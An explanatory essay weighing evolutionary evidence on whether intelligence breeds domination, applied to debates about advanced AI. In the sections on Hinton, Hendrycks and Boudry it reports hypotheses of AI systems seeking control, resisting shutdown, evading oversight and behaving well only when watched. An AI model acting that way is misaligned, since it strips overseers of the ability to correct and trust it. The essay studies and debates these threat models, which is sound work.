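# What Earth's Evolutionary History Can Show About Intelligence and Conflict

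## The question and the terms it needs

All known life on Earth descends from a single ancestor, and only one species, *Homo sapiens*, has built a technological civilisation and left a written history. A general lesson normally rests on many separate cases, and Earth may supply very few. People still draw general lessons from this record about how intelligence affects the creatures that have it. Some conclude that intelligent beings fight and dominate, others that they cooperate, and both groups now apply their conclusions to artificial intelligence as well as to apes.

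The evidence for the single ancestor is strong. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, note that all cellular life shares a genetic code, the machinery for building proteins, amino acids of the same handedness, and the use of ATP to carry energy. *A formal test of the theory of universal common ancestry* statistically compared common ancestry with models in which the major groups of organisms arose separately. Common ancestry fit the data far better, even allowing for genes that pass sideways between lineages. (A lineage is a line of descent. Two species share one until their last common ancestor and have separate ones after that.) Moody and colleagues date the ancestor to about 4.2 billion years ago and reconstruct a microbe with roughly 2,600 proteins. They also infer that other lineages lived beside it. Those lineages left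 no known descendants, so nobody can check whether life that began from one of them would have evolved differently. The ancestor had no nervous system, so everything that bears on intelligence evolved later, among its descendants.

### Five terms

Biologists have no agreed definition of intelligence. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarise a meeting of neuroscientists who study animals from flies to macaques. They settle for an informal definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected at least 71 others. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. This means solving varied problems flexibly, as crows do when they make tools to extract food they could not otherwise reach.

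Measuring intelligence is harder, because no single test suits a crow, an octopus and a macaque. Comparative studies therefore tend to use proxies, above all brain size relative to body size. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports that, in experiments with songbirds, brain size and a species' record of technical innovation in the wild both predicted how well birds solved problems in captivity. But associative learning, self-control and the ability to reverse a learned rule had no relation to innovation. Intelligence may therefore consist of several abilities, and brain size may track only some of them.

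Aggression is behaviour that harms or threatens another individual. Below, the word refers to aggression within a species unless another species is mentioned. Lethal aggression is the killing of members of one's own species, adults or infants. Researchers who study humans often add to the definition of aggression that the attacker must believe the act will do harm, as *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake* notes in its comparison of children with other primates. That condition would be hard to apply to fruit flies, though the males attack one another. *Social hierarchy is established and maintained with distinct acts of aggression* traces how particular acts set up and then maintain a ranking between them.

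Such a ranking is based on dominance, meaning priority over others in access to mates, food or status, won by force, threat or alliance. The idea goes back to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who recorded which hens in a yard pecked which and published the result in 1922 as a "pecking order". Specialists now use the word more narrowly. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) defines dominance as a pattern in repeated contests between two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Better access to food and mates often follows, but the paper leaves it out of the definition because mid-twentieth-century primatologists had used access to food and mating success as stand-ins for dominance, then found that neither was closely related to aggression. The question of whether intelligence leads to domination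 concerns the broader sense, but the warning still applies, since an animal can have priority without fighting for it. Spotted hyenas get their rank from their mothers, and in many primates subordinates keep out of a dominant's way.

Power-seeking is broader still and means acting to gain control over resources or other agents, by force or other means, whatever the motive. *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* reserves "dominance" for power that rests on physical force and uses "leverage" for power that rests on an economic asymmetry, as when one animal has something another wants but cannot take by force. Control over mating opportunities is one example of leverage. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* lists it, along with fighting ability and the support of allies, among the things that determine an individual's standing. Male chimpanzees are the clearest case of power-seeking through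 alliances. According to *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*, subordinate males were more likely to father offspring if they had a strong bond with the alpha male or many strong ties with other males. The definition leaves open whether such a male wants mates, protection or rank for its own sake.

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits others and that selection favours, or the agent chooses, at least partly because it benefits them. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, give the example of an elephant whose dung feeds a beetle. Elephants did not evolve to produce dung for the sake of beetles, so the benefit is only a by-product. Two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste also do not cooperate until one evolves to produce more waste because helping its partner benefits it in return. The helper may profit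 too under this definition. Mathew (2026), in *Cooperation*, also requires that the individual bear a cost to benefit others.

Mathew's examples of human cooperation include warfare as well as food sharing and childcare. Primatologists define a coalition as joint aggression by two or more individuals against at least one target (*Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*). Male chimpanzees, for example, patrol the borders of their territory together. *Sex-specific association patterns in bonobos and chimpanzees* describes defending that territory as probably among the riskiest things a chimpanzee does, since clashes between groups can kill, though they very rarely do at Taï, in West Africa. The males on a patrol cooperate with each other and act aggressively towards their neighbours. So "intelligence brings cooperation" and "intelligence brings conflict"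 can contradict each other only once someone specifies who cooperates with whom, and against whom.

### What "implies" can mean

The sentence "intelligence implies aggression" has at least three readings, and they need different evidence.

A link between intelligence and conflict may mean only that the two often occur together. To test this, a researcher has to compare the rate of aggression among intelligent species with the rate among other species, so a list of violent, intelligent animals is not enough. Strauss and colleagues report that nearly all animal societies have some kind of dominance hierarchy. Hens have one, as do chimpanzees, so the chimpanzee hierarchy is little evidence about intelligence. The comparison must also allow for phylogenetic signal, the tendency of related species to resemble each other because of shared descent. If two ape species both raid their neighbours,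 they may have inherited the habit from a shared ancestor, and counting them as two cases would overstate the evidence.

A causal reading makes a stronger claim, that greater intelligence makes a lineage more aggressive than it would otherwise have been. Even a clear correlation would not establish this, because there are other possible explanations. Frequent fighting might favour animals that can judge rivals and remember allies, so that aggression produces intelligence, or life in large groups might promote both. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by finding out which trait appeared first on the family tree, by breeding animals for larger brains and measuring their aggression, or by identifying a mechanism through which one trait leads to the other.

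Or the sentence may mean that intelligence cannot occur without aggression. One clear case of an intelligent species without aggression would refute this, but no number of agreeing cases could prove it. Conflict plainly occurs without intelligence, but that does not bear on this claim. The biologist Lee Alan Dugatkin finds power struggles between groups of Argentine ants, and *War and peace*, a review of social behaviour in infections, places the interactions of organisms in general on a scale from lethal combat to altruistic suicide. Moody and colleagues infer that the last universal common ancestor had an early immune system, which fits the idea that cells were already in an arms race with viruses more than three billion years before the first brain. An argument that intelligence requires aggression would have to come from general principles. The philosopher Carlos Mariscal accepts a biological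 generalisation as true of life anywhere only if its justification draws on principles of evolution and on no contingent facts about life on Earth. Geometry, for instance, limits the size of an unassisted cell on any planet through the ratio of its surface to its volume.

### Means and motive

Intelligence can be used in conflict without being the source of the motive for it. In Scientific American, Dugatkin describes animals that size up opponents, spy on others, change their behaviour when watched and form alliances to subdue rivals. These behaviours take some cognitive skill, and an animal that does them better will probably win more often. But such struggles are typically over food, territory and mates, which fruit flies also compete for, so the skill helps animals pursue goals that were there already. *Whither dominance?* similarly treats the personality traits that go with dominance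 as products of the ranked societies in which they evolved.

Intelligence would be a source of the motive if reasoning led a creature to want control. The best-known proposal for how this might happen is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. If the thesis is right, an agent with no inherited appetite for rank could still come to seek power because it recognized that control is useful. Observing clever animals use their intelligence in fights cannot settle whether this happens, because those animals already had the appetite. Cases where ability and motive vary independently are more informative. Domestication, in which an outside agent selects a population for traits that agent wants, may provide such cases, since a breeder can select for docility without selecting against the ability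 to solve problems.

### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Philosophers call a general version of this rule the law of likelihood. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support:

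likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation, if it is false)

One hypothesis is that intelligence makes species more prone to lethal aggression. In an invented example, a given intelligent species would kill its own kind with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so someone who gave the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance should raise that to 60 per cent after finding one such species that kills its own kind. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.06 would have the same effect, since only the ratio matters. A dominance hierarchy is much weaker evidence because nearly every animal society has one. The two probabilities might then be 0.99 and 0.95, which would move the same person from 50 per cent to 51.

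The likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. If five species that kill came from five unconnected lineages, and each gave a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent. If all five had inherited the habit from one ancestor, the combined ratio would be little more than 1.5. The probability of the observations if the hypothesis is false is also hard to estimate, because there are many alternative accounts of why animals kill, and each might give a different probability.

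Any such estimate depends on a reference class, the set of cases whose frequency is used to judge a new case. Humans are great apes, mammals and tool-makers, and the rate of lethal aggression need not be the same in all three groups. The best hope of finding independent cases within a single family tree is convergent evolution, in which lineages separately evolve a similar trait that their common ancestor lacked. Gogola and colleagues cite working memory in crows and primates, which relies on similar circuits in very differently built brains. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* adds that the many known instances seem to suggest that evolution is predictable, although similar traits can have quite different genetic causes. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence comes only from places where observers exist. Anyone who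 wonders how rare technological species are will live on a planet that produced one, even if very few planets do.

### Four positions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that superior intelligence brings power over the less intelligent, and cites gorillas as a warning because their survival now depends on human decisions. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection, not from intelligence. The biologist Luke McNally and colleagues link intelligence to cooperation, arguing that dealing with partners who might not return a favour rewards a more capable brain. In *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2019) doubts that Earth's record can support any general laws about life, because it is only a single example. This is known as the N = 1 problem.

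## The view that intelligence leads to dominance and conflict

### The gorilla problem

Gorillas and humans shared ancestors about ten million years ago. The human branch became far more intelligent, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what people decide. Russell calls the similar worry about machines "the gorilla problem". He defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines, a definition that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes.

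Russell (2022) reasons in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. Once people build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will therefore have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than they are. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do.

That definition does not require aggression. Russell expects the trouble to come from machines that pursue fixed objectives that people specified badly. Such a machine might act in advance to prevent interference, and people could lose control without the machine forming a hostile aim.

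The history of gorillas fits this reading. People cleared forest for farmland, timber and minerals, and they hunted gorillas mainly for meat. Hunters meant to kill gorillas, as any predator means to kill its prey, but hardly anyone set out to defeat them as rivals. Conservationists have since helped mountain gorilla numbers recover, which also took human power. Human abilities let people decide what happens to gorillas, and their decisions depended on what they wanted. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a large gap in capability leaves the weaker side at the mercy of the stronger, but almost no evidence that intelligence makes the stronger side hostile.

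Human power over gorillas is also a single case. Chimpanzees, orangutans and tigers now depend on human decisions too, but humans are the dominant species each time, so these examples add little evidence. Other gaps in intelligence have not had the same result. Gorillas, for example, are more intelligent than the small antelopes that share their forests, but they do not control whether those antelopes survive.

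Individual intelligence may not explain human power very well. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people lived by foraging and gorillas survived alongside them. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and industry less than 300 years ago. Human brains have not grown since farming began, but the stock of knowledge that people pass on has. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, credits language and culture with helping humans become the dominant species. He also notes that chimpanzees are about twice as strong as humans, pound for pound. Humans became top predators by planning and working together.

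Defenders of the intelligence explanation can reply that gorillas have never accumulated culture on anything like this scale, presumably because they lack abilities that humans have. That seems right, and it makes individual intelligence a precondition of human power. But the gorilla comparison seems to suggest that intelligence is also enough to produce that power. A lone genius in a forest has little power over gorillas, far less than an average person with a chainsaw and a logging company.

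The argument still applies to machines, but a machine's power would depend on its access to knowledge, tools and other agents as well as on its cleverness. Hendrycks expects AI systems to have those advantages. He estimates that a human brain can maintain around 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, and thinks AI systems could maintain thousands or even millions with one another.

### Hinton's claim about control

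Hendrycks quotes a more general claim by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. Hinton said that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton has long allowed one exception. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) reports him saying that the only example he knew was a mother and her baby. Hinton gave two reasons not to take much comfort from it: the mother is "wired" so that she cannot stand the baby's crying, and cares about its welfare, and the two are much closer in intelligence than he expects people and machines to be.

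By August 2025 Hinton was recommending the exception as a design for AI. He told a conference in Las Vegas that "a mother being controlled by her baby" was the only model available, and that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In an interview published that December, he said that evolution had put a huge amount of work into letting the baby control the mother, and that developers would have to do the equivalent work themselves (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). A year after the conference he was still making much the same argument, saying that people will not keep control of the machines by "just outthinking them so they can't escape", and must make them care about people more than about themselves (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

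Hinton's reason for expecting machines to take control, like Russell's, does not involve aggression. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying in September 2026 that a much smarter AI would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is the idea of instrumental convergence. In the interview with Lazarus, Hinton gives the example of a baby in a high chair who drops a spoon, watches its mother pick it up and drops it again. He thinks the baby is trying to get control of her, because control makes its other goals easier to achieve.

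The mother may not be the only exception, since parasites look like exceptions too. The lancet liver fluke has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. As Hendrycks describes, it makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke does this even though ants can learn routes and landmarks and nobody has shown anything comparable in a fluke. Cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests, and the foster parents then feed a chick that is not theirs.

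Hinton told Lazarus that the Covid virus is "not in charge" because it does not make decisions about what should happen. That is reasonable for a virus, but the test is hard to apply consistently. A fluke makes no decisions in this sense, and neither does a newborn when it cries. If control requires decisions, Hinton's exception covers only older babies, such as the one with the spoon. If control only requires that one creature's behaviour reliably serves another's ends, flukes and many other parasites also control their hosts.

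The baby strongly influences what its mother wants, but she does not exactly obey it. She decides where it sleeps and what it eats, and she overrules it when it reaches for a knife. By Russell's definition the baby has hardly any power, since it gets what it wants only as long as she wants to provide it.

The less intelligent creature didn't gain control by thinking in any of these cases. Over many generations, natural selection adapted the fluke to its host's nervous system and shaped mothers to respond to infants who carry copies of their genes. So Hinton's claim is wrong if it means that less intelligent creatures almost never control more intelligent ones. The counterexamples don't refute it if it means that no creature keeps control of a much more intelligent one by outwitting it, which is close to what Hinton now argues.

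The parasites raise a difficulty for Hinton's remedy. An ant that understood what the fluke was doing would presumably want to be rid of it, and a highly intelligent machine could discover whatever its designers had built into it. Hinton replies, in the interview with Zhao, that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the child would suffer. This reply works only if the machine really cares about people. If it merely had a reflex that people could exploit, it would presumably want to be rid of that reflex, as the ant would of the fluke.

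Appealing to a track record also requires comparing how often less intelligent species control more intelligent ones with how often the reverse happens. In most pairs of species that differ in intelligence, neither controls the other. If control of any kind is rare between species, there would be few cases of a less intelligent species controlling a more intelligent one, whether or not intelligence brings control. Some ants herd aphids for their sugary secretions, while most vertebrates, which have far larger brains, herd nothing. Most of the clear cases in which a more intelligent species manages a less intelligent one involve humans, so this evidence rests largely on the same single case as the gorilla problem.

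### Alexander and the balance of power

Russell and Hinton consider what a more intelligent party can do to a less intelligent one. The American evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander argued that human intelligence itself came largely from conflict between humans.

Alexander argued that as early humans became better at handling predators, hunger and climate, other people became the main obstacle to leaving descendants. A small group was in danger from a larger or better-organised neighbour, so people gained by living in groups that could match their rivals. When one group grew or found better allies, its neighbours had to do the same. The hypothesis takes its name from this balance of power. Individuals did better if they could predict what others would do, plan several moves ahead and hold alliances together. But their rivals' descendants improved as well, so no level of intelligence gave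 a lasting advantage. This competition could explain why human intelligence so far exceeds what foraging seems to require.

The hypothesis does not make people simply aggressive. A group that wastes its strength on internal quarrels will do badly against its neighbours, so Alexander also had to explain how members' interests come into line. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, cites him among the sources of one explanation, the policing of competition within groups, and gives it a mathematical form. Steven Frank, also an evolutionary biologist, starts with a group that depends on a shared resource:

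individual success = (I / G) × (1 − G)

Here I is how hard one individual competes for a share, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G is the average for the group. The first factor is the individual's share, and the second is the value of the resource, which falls as members compete harder. Frank finds that nobody can gain by deviating when everyone competes at level 1 − r, where r is the correlation between an individual's behaviour and the group's. If r is 0, everyone competes as hard as possible and the resource is worth nothing. If r is 0.5, half of its value remains.

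Close relatives may have a high r, but members of a large human group usually will not. Frank therefore lets individuals spend some of their own resources on policing. The more the group polices, the more of the resource its members share equally, and the less there is to fight over. Individuals can then gain little by taking from their neighbours, so they do best by raising the value of what everyone shares.

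In this model, no group attacks another, and members can gain from policing simply because it protects something they all use. So cooperation within human groups is not, on its own, evidence that those groups evolved in a state of war. Policing does not require much intelligence either, since Frank treats repression of competition as one of the basic processes behind biological cooperation in general.

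Alexander's hypothesis has little archaeological support. Human brains reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, while the earliest clear signs of fighting between groups, such as burials in the Nile valley with stone points among the bones, are less than 20,000 years old. Few skeletons survive from earlier periods, so the gap does not refute the hypothesis, but the fighting that supposedly drove brain growth is mostly an inference.

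Conflict between groups also cannot be sufficient to produce human-level intelligence. Argentine ant colonies fight each other, and chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains, kill members of neighbouring groups. Alexander could reply that neither species had controlled its other dangers so well that its own kind became the main threat. That may be true, but only the human lineage has met this condition to the degree he had in mind, so nobody can check whether another lineage that met it would have evolved similar intelligence.

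Alexander's main claim is that conflict produced intelligence. If he was right, that would explain why a species with a violent past is clever, but it would not show that cleverness makes a species violent. In one part of his account, intelligence does contribute to conflict, because it helped people remove other dangers, leaving other people as the danger that remained. That step depends on intelligent creatures competing for mates, food and territory, as all animals do.

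### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hinton suggested to Lazarus that several advanced AI systems might evolve in competition, with the one that copied itself the most replacing the rest. In an earlier, more detailed argument of this kind, Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

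Hendrycks takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He thinks AI development meets all three. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many kinds of agent. Developers modify old systems to make new ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data. Customers adopt some systems more than others, and rivals copy the successful ones.

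None of this requires genes. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form it is:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here, z is the trait, w is the number of successors a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection and is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how much successors differ from the versions they came from.

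Competition between developers affects the first term. In Hendrycks's example, a responsible company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to do better, and more companies will want one like it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. Companies that hold back lose ground to those that do not, so Hendrycks expects them to drop human oversight.

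The argument is most open to challenge on the second term, because developers can change a system before they release its successor. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents cut corners and that these leave 1.2 successors for every one left by a careful agent. After ten rounds about 41 per cent of agents will cut corners, and after twenty about 81 per cent. But if developers find and correct one in five of the corner-cutting successors in every round, the share falls from the first round. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so meeting them shows that selection is at work but not whether it is stronger than deliberate correction.

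Hendrycks would answer that correction costs money and time, so competition will weaken it. As evidence he describes a shift from programs such as Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that teach themselves and that nobody fully understands. This loss of transparency makes faults harder to find, but it does not show that the newer systems are more selfish. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented coordination could stop the competitive struggle. There are some signs that developers want such coordination. Ma reports that OpenAI and SpaceX backed a call by their rival Anthropic to slow the development of the most advanced models, although backing such a call is easier than slowing down.

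Hendrycks uses animal behaviour to show that selection favours selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. He cites an estimate that infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear, since its carriers would father fewer cubs.

Animals also help each other, and Hendrycks considers whether the reasons they do so would lead AI systems to help humans. Helping relatives can spread when the benefit to them, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses, but humans and AI systems are not kin. Returning favours is worthwhile only while the other side has something to offer. He observes that people seldom cooperate with ravens, and far more capable machines might have as little use for people. Competition between groups rewards loyalty within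 each group, but AI systems may count only one another as members of theirs. He allows that machines might reason their way to morality, but this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the machines act on them.

These are good reasons not to assume that machines will be kind. But Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, to describe behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A popular model of dishwasher might also be selfish by this definition. Hendrycks concludes that successful AI systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is much harder to show than that they will be selfish in this sense.

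Hendrycks's account of selfishness also depends little on intelligence. The fluke is selfish by his definition, though it hardly thinks. He attributes selfishness to competition and uses intelligence to explain why people could not contain a selfish agent that anticipated their plans. His argument would not cover a very intelligent system that had not been selected for selfishness, though Russell's concerns could still apply to it.

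Much therefore depends on who does the selecting. Customers and developers choose which AI systems to copy, whereas nobody chooses which wild lions breed. Hendrycks himself lists usefulness to the user among the traits that would help a system spread. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry object on these grounds that AI development is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Hendrycks's best reply is that people can select only for what they can observe. A system that only appears useful may spread as fast as one that is, and the difference becomes harder to detect as systems become more knowledgeable than the people who judge them.

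## The view that natural selection, not intelligence, produces the drive to dominate

Hendrycks traces selfishness to competition more than to intelligence. Zador and LeCun, who are among the people least worried about AI, also think that natural selection gave animals their drive to dominate. They conclude that machines, which did not evolve, will lack it.

### Intelligence as a means

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal must come from elsewhere. In animals, they argue, it comes from natural selection, which built the drive to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest species. Intelligence spread because it served those ends, as horns and claws did, and it doesn't create a wish to dominate any more than they do. In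 their view, people link intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used their wits to gain rank. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

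Comparing the sexes is a good way to separate intelligence from the drive to dominate. Male and female elephants share nearly all their genes and presumably have similar minds, so intelligence can hardly explain why the males fight more. The point about testosterone is weaker. The hormone cannot be the whole explanation, because female African savanna elephants also form hierarchies, ordered mostly by age. But these elephants support the main argument, since nobody supposes they are much more intelligent than Asian elephants.

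This view is harder to extend from animals to machines. If natural selection gave animals their drive for rank, a machine has not inherited that drive the way a chimpanzee has. But it might still come to seek control through reasoning, or through training on the writings of people who want control.

### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made much the same argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". He thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, natural selection produced despots and serial killers by acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that few people who predict disaster expect AI to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate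 anyone. He might have had in mind people like the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who expected thinking machines to be "ambitious, hungry for power" in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), an essay in the same collection.

In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), Pinker explains why intelligence and the drive to dominate seem to belong together. Natural selection is competitive, so reasoning in human brains comes "bundled" with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Engineers could build a system that reasons but lacks those goals. It might think like a shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat.

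The argument seems logically sound, because a brilliant shmoo is not a contradiction. Pinker's comparison with women gives it weaker support. Women are products of the same natural selection as men, so if they lack the urge to dominate, natural selection does not always produce it. Some women plainly have had that urge. Catherine the Great, for example, took the Russian throne from her husband and then enlarged the empire. Boudry quotes Pinker on women with approval in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women too have a strong instinct for self-preservation and will not let others rewrite their goals. An AI with those two traits would be very hard to switch off, even without an urge to dominate.

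Pinker's reassurance also rested on an expectation that AI would progress slowly. He wrote in 2015 that AI was advancing slowly enough for people to add safeguards at every stage, and in 2018 that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence. Progress has been far faster than he expected, so this reason for reassurance no longer holds, but the distinction between being clever and wanting power does not depend on how fast AI advances.

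### Degrees of natural selection

Zador, LeCun and Pinker assume that AI systems are not products of natural selection, which Hendrycks disputes. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's premise that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success), but they deny that selfish machines follow from it. The three conditions are only a minimum, and processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian.

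This idea comes from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. His 2009 book places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose axes are the ways in which such processes differ. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews with the same title as the book, list five of them:

- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If copying is too inaccurate, improvements disappear faster than they accumulate.
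- Abundance of variation (V) is how much individuals differ, which gives selection something to work on.
- Competition over reproduction (α) is how far one individual's success in reproducing comes at the expense of others.
- Continuity (C) is high when small changes in an organism make small differences to its success. When small changes cause large jumps instead, a population cannot improve step by step and gets stuck.
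- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is how far individuals succeed because of their own traits. When it is very low, luck decides who reproduces, and the population merely drifts.

The cells of a human body are an example of a population that scores low. They divide and vary but hardly compete, and a cell's chance of contributing to the next generation depends on whether it is in an ovary or a testis, however well it functions. Godfrey-Smith calls an evolutionary shift in this direction "de-Darwinizing". Cancer partly reverses this shift, because tumour cells compete again.

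AI development departs from the standard case in some of these ways. Companies borrow each other's techniques, so a new system has many parents, and engineers may replace a whole design where evolution would adjust it slightly. But Boudry and Friederich give most weight to direction by an intelligent agent. An engineer has some idea what a change will do before trying it. An engineer or breeder also decides which variants to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider this second kind of control more important.

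Dog breeding scores fairly high on all five of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions. Puppies inherit their parents' genes faithfully, they differ from one another, only some of them get to breed, a slightly calmer temper slightly improves a puppy's chances, and the breeder chooses puppies for their own traits. Direction is not among the five, so breeding by a foresighted agent scores low only if direction is added as a further dimension. Dennett later added dimensions of that kind, which run from random to directed search, from bottom-up to top-down design, and from no comprehension to a great deal. Boudry and Friederich rely on them.

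Godfrey-Smith comes close to this idea when he discusses culture. A review of his *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that the Darwinian pattern will disappear once people combine too many sources of information and handle it too intelligently. The reviewer interprets this as a loss of heredity, as when a song borrows from so many others that it resembles none of them. By contrast, a breeder who picks the calmest puppy in a litter leaves heredity intact.

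A low score does not make the product safe, either. Missiles are dangerous even though engineers design them without natural selection. Direction matters to Hendrycks's conclusion more narrowly, because a selector with foresight can favour traits that blind selection would eliminate.

### Dogs and their breeders

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs, which meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary in temper, partly inherit it, and differ in how many puppies they leave. Many breeds are nevertheless meek and obedient. If Lewontin's conditions were enough to produce selfish and domineering animals, thousands of years of breeding should have made dogs at least as dangerous as wolves. But people killed dogs that attacked them, or kept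 them from breeding, which made aggression towards humans a serious handicap.

Some breeders wanted the opposite and developed pit bull terriers to fight. Boudry and Friederich also mention the American Bully XL, which they say can endanger even its owners. Fighting dogs and lapdogs descend from the same wolves and differ because their breeders had different aims. The contrast is one of averages, since dogs within a breed vary and upbringing matters too. But a fighting dog is not obviously cleverer than a spaniel. Aggression has gone up in some breeds and down in others without any matching change in intelligence, which is good evidence that the two can vary separately.

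A domesticated system is therefore not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them in this sense.

Hendrycks's broad sense of "selfish" would cover even the genes for a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, which spread because people found the ears cute. Having those genes doesn't make the spaniel itself more selfish, let alone more domineering.

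But breeding has left the survival instinct largely in place. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, observes that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle violently at slaughter unless someone stuns them first. Farmers have had little reason to remove this instinct, since a calf that ignored danger would seldom survive to slaughter age. So no farm animal is an example of the fully submissive creature that Boudry would like AI developers to aim for. His example comes from a Douglas Adams novel, in which a cow recommends cuts of its own meat to diners, and Pinker's comes from a comic strip.

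### Limits of the comparison with breeding

Hendrycks thinks competition will push developers to neglect safety, whatever they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. They add that nuclear power has become safer too. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and its makers understand it poorly. AI failures may also be harder to notice than plane crashes, which everyone hears about and investigators can usually explain. If an AI system behaves well whenever anyone is watching, its customers have no reason to avoid it.

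A different objection comes from *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. The three see danger even in breeder scenarios because of what AI developers select for. Farmers select for milk or fur, which has little effect on whether they can control the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, makes the related point that humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

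Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. They show that a skill can grow enormously without bringing any wish for power. But a chess program does not know that it is being evaluated, and Müller and his colleagues have more reason to worry about a system that understands its evaluators. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. He is right, but breeders could usually try again when a dog turned out badly.

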